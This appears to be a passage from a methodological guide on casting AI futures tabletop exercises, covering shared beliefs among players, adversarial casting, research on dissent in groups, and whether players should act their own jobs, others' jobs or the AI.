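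The uniform result also suggests that something other than the players' beliefs produced it. If 40 teams had faced the choice and each had even a 10% chance of waiting, all 40 would have deployed only about one time in 70. The number of teams that faced it is not reported, and the teams were not independent, but a mixture of more and less cautious players should have produced a few exceptions. Casts made up mostly of professionals did the same as casts with almost no experts. All the games had the same rules, drew on a small group of facilitators, and put the decision at the end of a long session.

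Players' beliefs mattered earlier in the games, when caution meant giving up less. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators attributed this partly to the players' own leanings, or else to a cynical attempt to gain influence. Some teams agreed to pause development before reaching the most powerful systems, and those games often ended better, though the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. In the few games where parties agreed to slow down, at least one usually broke the agreement in secret.

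Players also generally portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either government. A player who fears AI companies may play a chief executive as reckless, so his beliefs about safety may lead him to press the button.

An organiser could separate these explanations by changing the game in two ways. They could run similar casts with and without the victory conditions, adding a turn after deployment so that the consequences of waiting can play out. They could also have each player write down privately, when deciding, what the company would do and what the player would do in its place. If teams deploy with the victory conditions but wait without them, the rules were responsible. If players write that they would wait but the company wouldn't, the finding reflects what people in AI safety think of AI companies. Until someone runs these tests, the 43 games don't support the claim that safety-minded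 executives would deploy.

### Two Moonshots, where the players disagreed

In RAND's runs of another scenario, players in the same cast held different beliefs about AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players advised the US president and a facilitator acted as national security adviser. In the first turn, players learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and it asked for direct government support.

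The players all had the same facts, but their advice depended on what they already believed. It depended first on what they meant by AGI, which determined how much time they seemed to have. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to require skipping the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously the options that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

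If every player in the same scenario believed in the first-mover advantage, they would probably agree on an emergency programme within the hour, and the organisers would report that officials favoured rapid action when faced with a Chinese moonshot. Readers would take this as a finding about the crisis. They would not see that it reflected the players' shared belief, because nobody had argued for anything else.

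One weakness of the RAND evidence is that the players' beliefs and recommendations came out of the same conversation. A player who already wanted to race China may have adopted a belief in the first-mover advantage to justify that recommendation. Predd and colleagues describe players' judgements as shaping their recommendations, which is the likelier direction for most players, but only a record of what each player believed beforehand could settle it. Girven's hope that each run in the series adds data on how people reason under deep uncertainty also depends on such a record, because it's hard to see how a player reasoned without knowing what he or she believed at the start.

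### Acting out one's own scenario

Shared beliefs are hardest to notice when a group writes a scenario, runs exercises that begin from it, and then learns from what happens. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which American and Chinese companies hand their research over to AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, wrote its content. According to the project's *About Us* page, "more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of different people" informed the scenario. The page also gives a total of over 30 runs, which presumably includes later ones. The exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy.

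Players can therefore teach the authors something about what governments and companies might do after April 2027. They can't show that the programming system arrives in 2031 instead, or that the theft fails, because both events have already happened when play begins. The authors sensibly chose this starting point because they regard it as the last moment at which their story is anywhere near a robust prediction, but the choice leaves the dates untested. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say in the scenario's notes that they differ among themselves on timing, and that the story roughly follows their mode, the single most likely date. Their median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is somewhat later, so players start in a world that the authors think will more probably come later than depicted.

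The authors say the exercises helped inform their thinking, and that many participants found the same. But the authors don't name any event, date or decision in the scenario that they changed because of a run. In their notes, they base particular estimates on calculations, published research and conversations with people at AI companies, not on anything that happened in a run. It's fair to say that the exercises influenced the authors in ways they haven't specified, but not that hundreds of players tested the scenario, let alone endorsed it.

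Some of the reported results also follow from the starting point. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and every run includes cyberattacks. Neither is surprising, since play starts with research already speeding up and one successful theft. The results that varied between runs are more informative. Governments sometimes left power to the leading company, China sometimes invaded Taiwan, and a few runs escalated to a world war.

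The authors did look for criticism elsewhere. Hundreds of people reviewed the text, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of companies' claims about language models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts. The AI Futures Project also offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Reviewers can challenge premises that players have to accept, so these checks probably improve the forecast more than another ten runs of the exercise would.

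Separate groups can also influence each other's work. CFG, a European think tank that built its own AI scenarios, convened an independent group of experts but also sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project thanks Matt Chessen, who co-wrote RAND's *Two Moonshots*, as a reviewer. Reading each other's drafts is proper and expected in so small a field, but when several scenarios or exercises reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked apart.

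An organiser can weaken the loop by taking the premises from someone else. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises based on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose countries were under attack from criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing. The organisers still wrote the crisis, but the players could look up its premises in a document that neither they nor the organisers had written for the exercise.

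### What like-minded players do well

Players who agree on the basics can get further in an afternoon, because nobody has to explain what it means to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or why a company might not be able to tell whether its model is safe. In the early turns of Intelligence Rising, especially before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, players tended to discuss data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and reached catastrophic risks only later. A cast that spends the first hour of a two-hour exercise agreeing that the subject is real will produce very few ideas about what to do.

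An exercise can also reveal sharp disagreements among people who share a worldview. Eight researchers who all fear uncontrolled AI may find by the third turn that half of them want the government to take over the leading company, while the other half fear government control more than they fear the AI. They may not have noticed this before because they usually agreed with each other at conferences. If sceptics had been playing, they would have brought the discussion back to whether the AI was dangerous at all.

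Whether a like-minded cast is a fault therefore depends on the claim the organiser wants to make. Players who accept that AGI will arrive by 2030 and give its owner a lasting advantage are well placed to explore the problems a treaty would run into if both were true. The problem arises when the published summary leaves out those conditions after the debrief included them. An organiser who wants to make the claim without the conditions needs players who doubt them, and choosing those players is a separate task.

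### A questionnaire to give players beforehand

The organiser can find out which conditions a cast has taken for granted by asking eight questions, which takes about ten minutes. Players should answer alone and in writing, before they see the scenario, since a scenario set in 2029 will pull their date estimates towards 2029. If players use code numbers instead of names, the organiser can match their answers to later decisions while keeping them anonymous. The facilitator and the scenario writer should answer too, because their beliefs affect every ruling.

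| Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|
| 1. By what year is there an even chance that AI can do the whole job of a researcher at a leading AI company? | A year, or "never" |
| 2. What would an AI system have to do before you called it AGI? | One sentence |
| 3. One country gets such a system a year before any other. How large is its advantage ten years later? | None, some, large or decisive |
| 4. How likely is it that AI will kill or permanently disempower most people by 2100? | A percentage |
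| 5. Which would be worse for your country: a rival state winning the lead in AI, or every state pressing ahead with too little safety work? | A mark on a seven-point scale between the two |
| 6. A company finds serious safety faults in a new model, and its closest rival is a month behind. How likely is the company to delay release by three months? Should it? | A percentage, then yes or no |
| 7. How likely is the United States to keep to a signed AI treaty for five years? How likely is China? | Two percentages |
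| 8. How did you hear about this exercise, and how many of the other players do you already know? | A few words and a number |

The spread of the answers matters more than the average. If nine of ten players choose "decisive" for question 3, the organiser should expect a race, and should either find people who disagree or write the belief into the claim as a condition. Question 6 has separate parts for what a company would do and what it should do, because a player who personally wants to wait may still play a company recklessly if they expect companies to be reckless. If the answers to question 1 all fall within three years of each other, the players agree far more closely than AI experts do in surveys, and the facilitator should roll a die for the technology as well as for the theft.

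## Adding players who disagree

When nearly everyone in a cast holds the same view of AI, the organiser can recruit people who don't. Adversarial casting means choosing players because they disagree with the others or have reason to oppose them. An organiser can appoint a devil's advocate (someone told to argue against whatever the group favours), mix professions, mix beliefs about AI, invite people whose interests conflict, or run separate groups that hold different beliefs.

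| Method | What it adds | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | An objection to every plan, from someone already invited | One player's own opinion | The others humour the objector, or defend their plan harder |
| Mixed professions | Facts and options that one field lacks | Time spent explaining terms | Players know different things but hold the same view of AI |
| Mixed beliefs about AI | Doubts about premises that the rest accept | A longer search for players, and slower play | The group argues about whether the scenario could happen and never responds to it |
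| Opposed interests | Moves and refusals from people who know one side from within | Candour, since rivals guard what they tell each other | Players perform for their own side, or critics play their opponents as villains |
| Separate groups | A comparison between casts that differ in belief | Twice the players and more staff time | Nobody challenges either group, and a chance difference looks meaningful |

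### Why chance rarely supplies dissenters

A long invitation list may not bring in even one sceptic unless the organiser makes a special effort to recruit them. Suppose an organiser draws 12 players at random from a pool in which 5% of people reject the common view. Each player has a 95% chance of sharing the view, so the chance that all 12 share it is 0.95¹², or 54%. The chance of exactly one dissenter is 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹, or 34%. The cast therefore has at most one dissenter 88% of the time.

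| Share of the pool who disagree | No dissenter among 12 | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| 10% | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 25% | 3% | 13% | 84% |

Repeating the exercise doesn't help much. In ten runs drawn from the pool with 5% dissenters, about five would have no dissenter and only one would have two or more. The organiser would have to draw 93 people at random to be 95% sure of getting at least two. Recruiting by word of mouth probably makes this worse, because it clusters the dissenters in a few casts and leaves more casts with none.

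The remedy is to ask the questions about AI at sign-up and keep at least two seats for people whose answers differ from the rest. Two is a better minimum than one, partly because people cancel and partly because a lone dissenter is under more pressure to give way. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one real participant among actors who all gave the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants often went along with the actors, but much less often when one actor gave the right answer. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist who has long studied dissent, said that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger frees other people even when the challenger is wrong.

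Subjects in Asch's conformity experiments judged the lengths of lines in front of strangers, which is very different from defending a professional opinion. An economist who has doubted AI forecasts for ten years may hold her position without an ally. But she will have to answer every objection herself, and by the third turn the other players may treat her doubts as a personal quirk. If a second player asks for the same evidence, the facilitator has more reason to stop and address the point.

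Dissenters also need roles that let them affect the story. A sceptic has more influence as treasury secretary, who can refuse funding, than as a newspaper columnist, who can only object.

### What disagreement does to a group

The best experimental evidence comes from a puzzle that psychologists call a hidden profile. Each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling all their facts. A committee dealing with the theft of Corvane's model would be in this position if only the intelligence chief knew about the spies and only the chief executive knew about the missing testers.

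Groups are bad at pooling facts that only some members know. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes the original 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, in which 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the facts were scattered among members. Members tend to bargain over the preferences they arrived with, and they talk more about the facts that everyone already has.

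Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors had 135 three-person groups choose which of four candidates to hire in a hidden-profile task. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even if every member favoured a wrong candidate, and they did better still if one member favoured the right one. A single dissenter helped as much as three different opinions. Most of the benefit came from more intense discussion, and some from a more balanced use of the facts.

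Earlier results were less consistent. Stasser and Titus also divided groups into two camps, and these did no better than the groups that began in agreement, with 12% choosing the best option compared with 24%. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and others, half of the groups solved the puzzle when all three members preferred different options, compared with 5% when there was one dissenter and none when everyone agreed. But that puzzle had only three options, so in a group with three opinions someone always started with the right answer. The 2006 experiment deserves more weight because it removed this problem by adding a fourth option.

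An AI futures exercise has no correct candidate to find, so the success rates don't apply to it. Disagreement probably still helps, because a group that disagrees at the start talks longer and shares more of what its members know, which is the main purpose of system exploration.

### Appointing a devil's advocate

The easiest way to add disagreement is to ask someone to play devil's advocate. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and dropped the traditional version in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it heard instead from Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had sincerely accused her of being a fraud.

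Nemeth thinks the difference between Hitchens and an appointed advocate is crucial, and describes two experiments on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, which she began in 1998, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed by computer how much to pay a personal injury victim. All the real participants favoured a low sum, under $150,000. The messages they saw were scripted. In one condition, everybody agreed. In another, one person sincerely argued for a high sum. In a third, one person made the same arguments word for word after the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

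People who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held, as if the exchange had reassured them.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more convincing advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with scripted dissent, and participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. The researchers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. Assigning the role removed the effect even when everyone knew the advocate believed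 what she was arguing.

An organiser with one real sceptic should not make her the official devil's advocate, because the title gives the other players a reason to discount what she was going to say anyway.

Nemeth's participants read scripted messages and then wrote alone, so she measured individual thinking rather than group decisions, and appointed dissent may still help groups. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which devil's advocacy and similar techniques improved group decisions, though they suspect that part of the gain may come from the structure these techniques give a discussion. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that groups of three better resisted the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action when their members really disagreed and one of them also acted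 as devil's advocate. That suggests using an advocate to sharpen a disagreement that already exists.

These experiments didn't address role-play. When a sceptic playing the president in an AI futures exercise refuses to fund a crash programme, the other players can't tell whether they are hearing the player or the role. Nemeth argues that devil's advocates fail because people don't try to persuade someone who is playing a part. If she is right, much of the value of real dissent may be lost during play and return only when the facilitator asks, out of role, "Do you believe that?" A two-minute pause for that question after each turn is an easy precaution.

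### Mixing professions

A group with mixed professions is easier to assemble than one with mixed beliefs, because people's jobs are public. The main risk is assuming that players with different jobs also hold different opinions. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge or perspectives rather than appointing artificial dissenters.

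A cast of security officials will mostly propose things governments can do. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what everyone else could do. It identifies three roles for people outside government: managing technical risks while companies build and use AI, changing commercial incentives, and helping society stay stable as AI spreads. For instance, insurers, investors and large purchasers could make safety a condition of doing business. Employers and unions could plan for workers to change jobs, and a company using AI for important decisions could set out how a person overrides it. The paper draws on a review of published work, interviews and five tabletop exercises designed by RAND, so it can be hard to tell what a particular profession contributed.

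Officials alone might well have missed the insurers, but it is unclear whether the exercises found them, because the summary of the findings pools the games with the interviews and the published work. It identifies the interviewees as practitioners from business and civil society but doesn't describe the players. The idea could have come from an insurance executive during a game or from an article one of the researchers had read. A note-taker can easily settle this kind of question by recording who raised each new option and what that player does for a living.

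### Mixing beliefs about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, has gone furthest in getting people who disagree about AI to work on their disagreement. Its project was not a role-play, but it is directly relevant to what an organiser can expect from mixing believers and sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute recruited 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were specialists in relevant fields who were concerned about AI. The other eleven were sceptics, of whom two were specialists and nine were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

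At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants didn't attribute the change in their forecasts to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

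Some other collaborations have shifted people's views more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had done joint research with an opponent, about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Even so, a mixed cast is unlikely to agree by the end of an afternoon, and the exercise hasn't failed if they don't.

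The collaboration found that the sceptics and the concerned participants differed mainly on timing, which the eleven concerned participants would probably have missed by themselves. The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Readers can see what the sceptics added because the Institute recorded the two groups' forecasts separately.

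Neither side's forecasting record justifies letting it overrule the other. Most of the questions from the collaboration won't have answers until 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute has checked forecasts from an earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, against events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and specialists 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, but across all 38 resolved questions they were about equally accurate. Accuracy had almost no relation to how much long-term danger a person expected. An organiser might reasonably let sceptics question what AI would do to the world, while giving them less say over how fast the next model arrives.

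The Institute's latest survey also suggests how to choose a scenario that a mixed cast can play. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a different panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. People who disagree widely about extinction may therefore agree that a bad accident is likely. A mixed cast can spend its time deciding how to respond to a failed power grid, but given a machine takeover, it would spend that time debating whether one could happen.

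If the scenario has to include a disputed premise, the facilitator can collect written objections before play, ask everyone to accept the premise for the session, and return to the objections in the debrief. The Institute's survey did something similar. It asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, so that forecasters who thought rapid progress unlikely could still say what would follow from it. The facilitator can also settle an objection during play with a die roll. If a sceptic gives Corvane's new system an 80% chance of failing and the others say 10%, the facilitator can pick odds between the two and roll. These methods don't suit an exercise about the disputed premise itself, such as one on whether a government would believe a company's claim to have built AGI, because the purpose of that exercise is to argue about the claim.

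### Inviting opposed interests

People with opposed interests may agree on every fact and still want different things. The most fully described recent example of casting them comes from American politics. In May and June 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran five exercises about an authoritarian winning the presidency. According to the Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project* (2024), the 175 participants were Republicans, Democrats and independents, and included people who had served in the first Trump administration and in earlier administrations of both parties.

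Barton Gellman, who led the exercises with Rosa Brooks and Nils Gilman, described them in a Washington Post article republished by the Brennan Center (2024). About 35 people took part in each six-hour game, divided into a Red team around the president, a Blue team opposing Red, and a nonaligned team. Republicans or former Republicans played the president in every game, and the organisers asked them to base their decisions on Donald Trump's public promises.

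In one game the president ordered the military to clear protesters from American cities and tried to take control of the National Guard, the part-time forces normally under state governors, in all 50 states. The Blue governor resisted, as expected. The Red governor, played by a retired Republican state legislator, also resisted, although he was a political ally of the president. He wanted his soldiers at home in case of an emergency, and pointed out that many of them worked as police officers, firefighters and paramedics. Gellman calls this objection unexpected. After more resistance from other players, the president gave up on a full national call-up, though nothing came close to stopping him from using force against the protests.

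A cast of only the president's critics might have played the Red governor as an obedient partisan and missed a practical reason for an ally to refuse. But Gellman describes no run with such a cast, so we don't know whether a Democrat playing the governor would have thought of the paramedics.

The players were also less mixed than their party labels suggest. The Center classes participants by party and ideology, not by whether they supported the plans they were acting out, and some plainly didn't. One participant wrote in The New Republic's *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy* that the core conclusion was to do everything possible to get out the vote for Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent. Galen, in *America's Dark Future*, recalls that the organisers asked him to play one of the president's "ideological freaks" on the Red team. Someone who describes a role that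 way may play it energetically, but the president's real advisers would hardly recognise themselves in it. Two of the five games ended with Red overwhelming Blue, which may partly reflect how Red's critics imagined Red.

In an AI exercise, the equivalent test is whether the person playing the chip exporter wants to export chips. A campaigner for export controls who plays the exporter will make the arguments he has spent years rebutting, which are seldom the best ones. A real exporter will know which customers would switch suppliers, but may say less about it with a regulator in the room. Excluding the press and promising not to attribute remarks should help, as should inviting two exporters so that neither has to defend the whole industry.

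### Running separate groups

An organiser who fears derailment can run the same scenario in two rooms, one for believers and one for doubters. If the believers nationalise Corvane by the second turn while the doubters wait for evidence, the organiser learns how much the story depends on the players' beliefs. A single mixed cast would compromise, making that difference hard to see.

Recruiting the second group is the main expense. To find 12 dissenters, the organiser has to screen about 240 people if 5% of the pool disagrees, or about 48 if 25% does. The two sessions should otherwise be the same, with one facilitator running both. If dice affect the outcome, she should roll them once beforehand and use the results in both rooms. Otherwise a lucky theft in one room will look like an effect of the players' beliefs. The two groups should also have a similar mix of professions. The Forecasting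 Research Institute's sceptics were mostly superforecasters and its concerned participants were all specialists, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from their training.

Two runs are still too few to tell whether a difference between them came from the players' beliefs or from chance. If players write down their decisions privately before each discussion, the first turn gives 24 separate answers, which will show more reliably whether the groups differed from the start. Afterwards, each group can read the other's decisions and write down the step it finds hardest to believe, before the two meet for a joint debrief.

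## Playing one's own job, another's job or an AI

Once the players have agreed to come, the organiser has to decide who plays whom. Suppose a deputy secretary of commerce has accepted a place in the Corvane exercise. She could play her own job, which is called own-role play. She could also play the secretary she reports to, the Chinese minister she faces in real trade talks, or the AI system that Corvane has just trained. She knows her own job far better than the others, but it may still be the wrong role for her.

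### Playing one's own job

A player in her own job knows the procedures. If someone proposes halting exports of AI chips overnight, she knows who has to sign the order and which lawyer will object. She can also use what she learns. If she finds out during the exercise that nobody in her department has a phone number for Corvane's security team, she can get one the next morning. When the purpose is rehearsal, these advantages are usually enough reason to have people play their own jobs.

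The same player also brings her employer's position into the game. If her department has publicly opposed licensing AI models, she will probably oppose it in the game too, even if a real crisis would change her mind. The organiser then records that the commerce department would resist licensing, a position it had already made public.

Company staff have more to keep confidential. A security manager at an AI lab may know that his company would take three weeks to notice the theft of a model. He can't say so in front of a competitor and a regulator, and if he invents a figure, the others may take it for the real one. Rank also causes trouble when a director and two of her subordinates all play themselves. The subordinates will still work for her after the exercise, so they are unlikely to tell her that her plan is illegal.

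The best-known AI exercise in which people played their own jobs took place in June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and infrastructure, brought together more than 50 AI experts from the US government, other governments and companies. They spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated attack on an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* also lists Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the companies. According to CyberScoop (2024), CISA worked with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense, while the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. The participants therefore came from organisations that would have to contact each other in a real attack.

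Clayton Romans, who helped lead the CISA unit that ran the exercise, told Axios that it had helped the agency work out whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and had helped companies do the same. An exercise can produce that result only if people play their own jobs. A student playing OpenAI's head of security might make excellent decisions, but would not be the person to contact in a real attack.

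In the autumn, the data company Scale AI hosted another exercise in San Francisco, about an AI security incident affecting the financial sector. CISA then published a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. Much of it drew on feedback from the two exercises, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). It explains how to report suspicious behaviour and pass on public reports about new attackers, and what CISA may do with the information. CISA said about 150 specialists attended the two exercises, so the second was probably about twice as large as the first.

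About seven months after the first exercise, CISA published a playbook that security staff could use, which is a better record than most AI futures exercises have. But the claim that the players shaped the playbook comes mainly from CISA, which ran the exercises and wrote it. CISA also didn't disclose what incident the players faced in June. Axios describes this as standard practice, but it means outsiders can't tell which directions came from the players and which CISA would have written anyway.

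The exercises are weaker evidence about whether companies would report an attack, because a company that would hesitate to do so is unlikely to admit it in front of the FBI. In CISA's press release, Scale AI's head of security said the company was "proud to participate" and the chief executive of Protect AI, a security company, called taking part an honour, but a press release is unlikely to include dissent. The players could establish that the reporting procedure was workable, but not that companies would follow it.

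An organiser can avoid some of these problems by giving a player the same job in a fictional organisation. The security manager plays Corvane's head of security. He can still use his knowledge of how a lab investigates a theft, and he can blame the three-week delay on an invented company. This works less well for government, because there is only one US Department of Commerce. For officials, it's easier to seat bosses and subordinates at separate tables, or to have everyone write down a move before the most senior person speaks.

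### Playing one's boss

Senior officials played cabinet members in the German, Dutch and French exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran. RAND Europe developed the sessions with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In RAND's American series, players similarly sit as a mock Principals Committee.

Senior officials are likely to know the job above theirs, because they write the briefings, sit in on some of the meetings and see which advice a minister ignores. Playing a minister also gives an official a reason to drop her department's position, since a cabinet has to weigh departments against each other. She learns what a minister will ask her for in a crisis, which is useful in her own job. Officials are easier to recruit than ministers, though still not easy.

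In the first turn, criminals were using the government-backed model FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

The officials did take up at least one concern that weighs more on ministers than on their staff. The state had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and suffering political damage. But most of the priorities from the sessions were staff work. The players wanted agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, reviews of how exposed infrastructure is to AI-enabled attacks, and an independent ability to test models. Without thresholds, they had spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to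 it.

A government in that position may need thresholds and reviews above all, or officials may notice the absence of the documents they would have to write. Three sessions with officials and none with ministers can't show which explanation is right. Agreement across the three countries doesn't help much, because all the players were officials and all faced the same script. The results are best read as what senior officials think ministers would need from them. That is useful to a civil service, probably more so than a guess at how the cabinet would vote.

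The arrangement gets worse with distance. A junior analyst playing the president has to rely on the same books and television as everyone else.

### Playing someone else's job

Most organisers have to give some roles to outsiders, if only because Chinese officials won't attend. They may also do it to teach a player about the pressures the other side faces. Either way, the player lacks first-hand knowledge of the job.

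Researchers at Georgia Tech filled every seat this way in a half-day crisis simulation designed by the university's AI Safety Initiative with its Model UN group. Faculty members played governments, companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and received a stream of mock press releases and intelligence reports. From a preliminary World Health Organization report, they learned that pathogens made with the help of AI were spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, which confused the other players and damaged the game's economy.

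"There's just no way I could have predicted that response," said Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation. He thought it revealed a lot about how unprepared countries might react. It may have, but his surprise mainly reflects his own expectations. The player, like everyone else in the room, had presumably seen how China responded to Covid-19, and repeating that response is a sensible guess by someone who has never governed China. The organiser could learn more by asking the player why she chose it. If she thought Chinese leaders would see a lockdown as their most practised tool, a specialist on China could check that reasoning. If she couldn't think of anything else to do, her move isn't evidence of how Beijing would act.

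The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar exercise at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. People from government, industry, universities and think tanks heard about the institute's research on AI risks, then played roles such as the CIA, the State Department and China. In the scenario, unclear intelligence suggested that a leading AI lab might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI emerged later.

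Afterwards one attendee, Peter Huang, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual." He may well be right, and RAND's players also found response plans missing. But a role-play is a poor way to find out whether a plan exists when the players come from outside the agencies they represent. If the CIA had a plan, a think-tank researcher playing the CIA wouldn't know about it, and a real CIA officer might not be free to mention it. Either way, the other attendees would conclude that there was no plan. An organiser who wants to claim that no plan exists would do better to ask the agencies.

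Players can also struggle with a role they know well. In the games that Avin and colleagues ran, players who struggled with company roles lacked information, which a longer brief can partly supply. But in Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. They probably found it hard to argue sincerely for policies they had just spent an hour opposing, or had opposed for years. Lack of information can hardly be the reason, since Americans hear about both parties every day. When an election changes the president during a game, the organiser can have another player take over the role.

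Having a side also changes how a player reads the evidence. Avin and colleagues cite Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), whose paper *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* found that people interpreted the same briefing material differently depending on their assigned role. Suppose everyone in the Corvane exercise reads that China has "probably" obtained the company's model. The player acting as US president may treat the theft as a fact, while the one acting as Chinese president may see an unproven accusation. Their quarrel is realistic, because real leaders also have a side to defend when they read intelligence. But it's a problem if the organiser later treats the players as neutral experts, because someone who has defended Corvane's secrecy for four hours is a poor judge of whether it was justified.

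The organiser can limit the damage by handing out the common facts, collecting each player's private judgement of them, and only then revealing the roles. If players receive their roles a week ahead so that they can read up on them, the organiser should collect the judgements before then.

Avin and colleagues tried several ways of preparing people for unfamiliar roles. In some games, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to discuss the player's interests and fill out the role. This takes two to four hours for eight players, so it makes sense to reserve it for the least familiar roles. In other games, the facilitator told players which roles were available and asked them to do their own reading. This takes the facilitator almost no time but doesn't prepare players who skip the reading. For their eight-player game, Avin and colleagues wrote a sheet on each organisation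 and each character.

They also told players to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints, but not too cautiously. About one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. If eight players each take two actions a turn for five turns, about eight of their actions should be long shots. A note-taker can tell these from the moves players consider normal by asking players for their odds as they submit each action. If the player representing China had put a 10% chance on closing the borders, the others should have treated it as a remote possibility, but at 80% it would have been worth arguing over whether China was that likely to do it.

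### Playing the AI

The AI Futures Project's exercise has a player for the AI. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* gives the US president, China and the chief executive of the leading AI company as examples of the other roles. Past players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The project's description doesn't include which roles they played. This matters for interpreting the results, because an OpenAI researcher would know a good deal about a lab chief executive's job but little about the president's.

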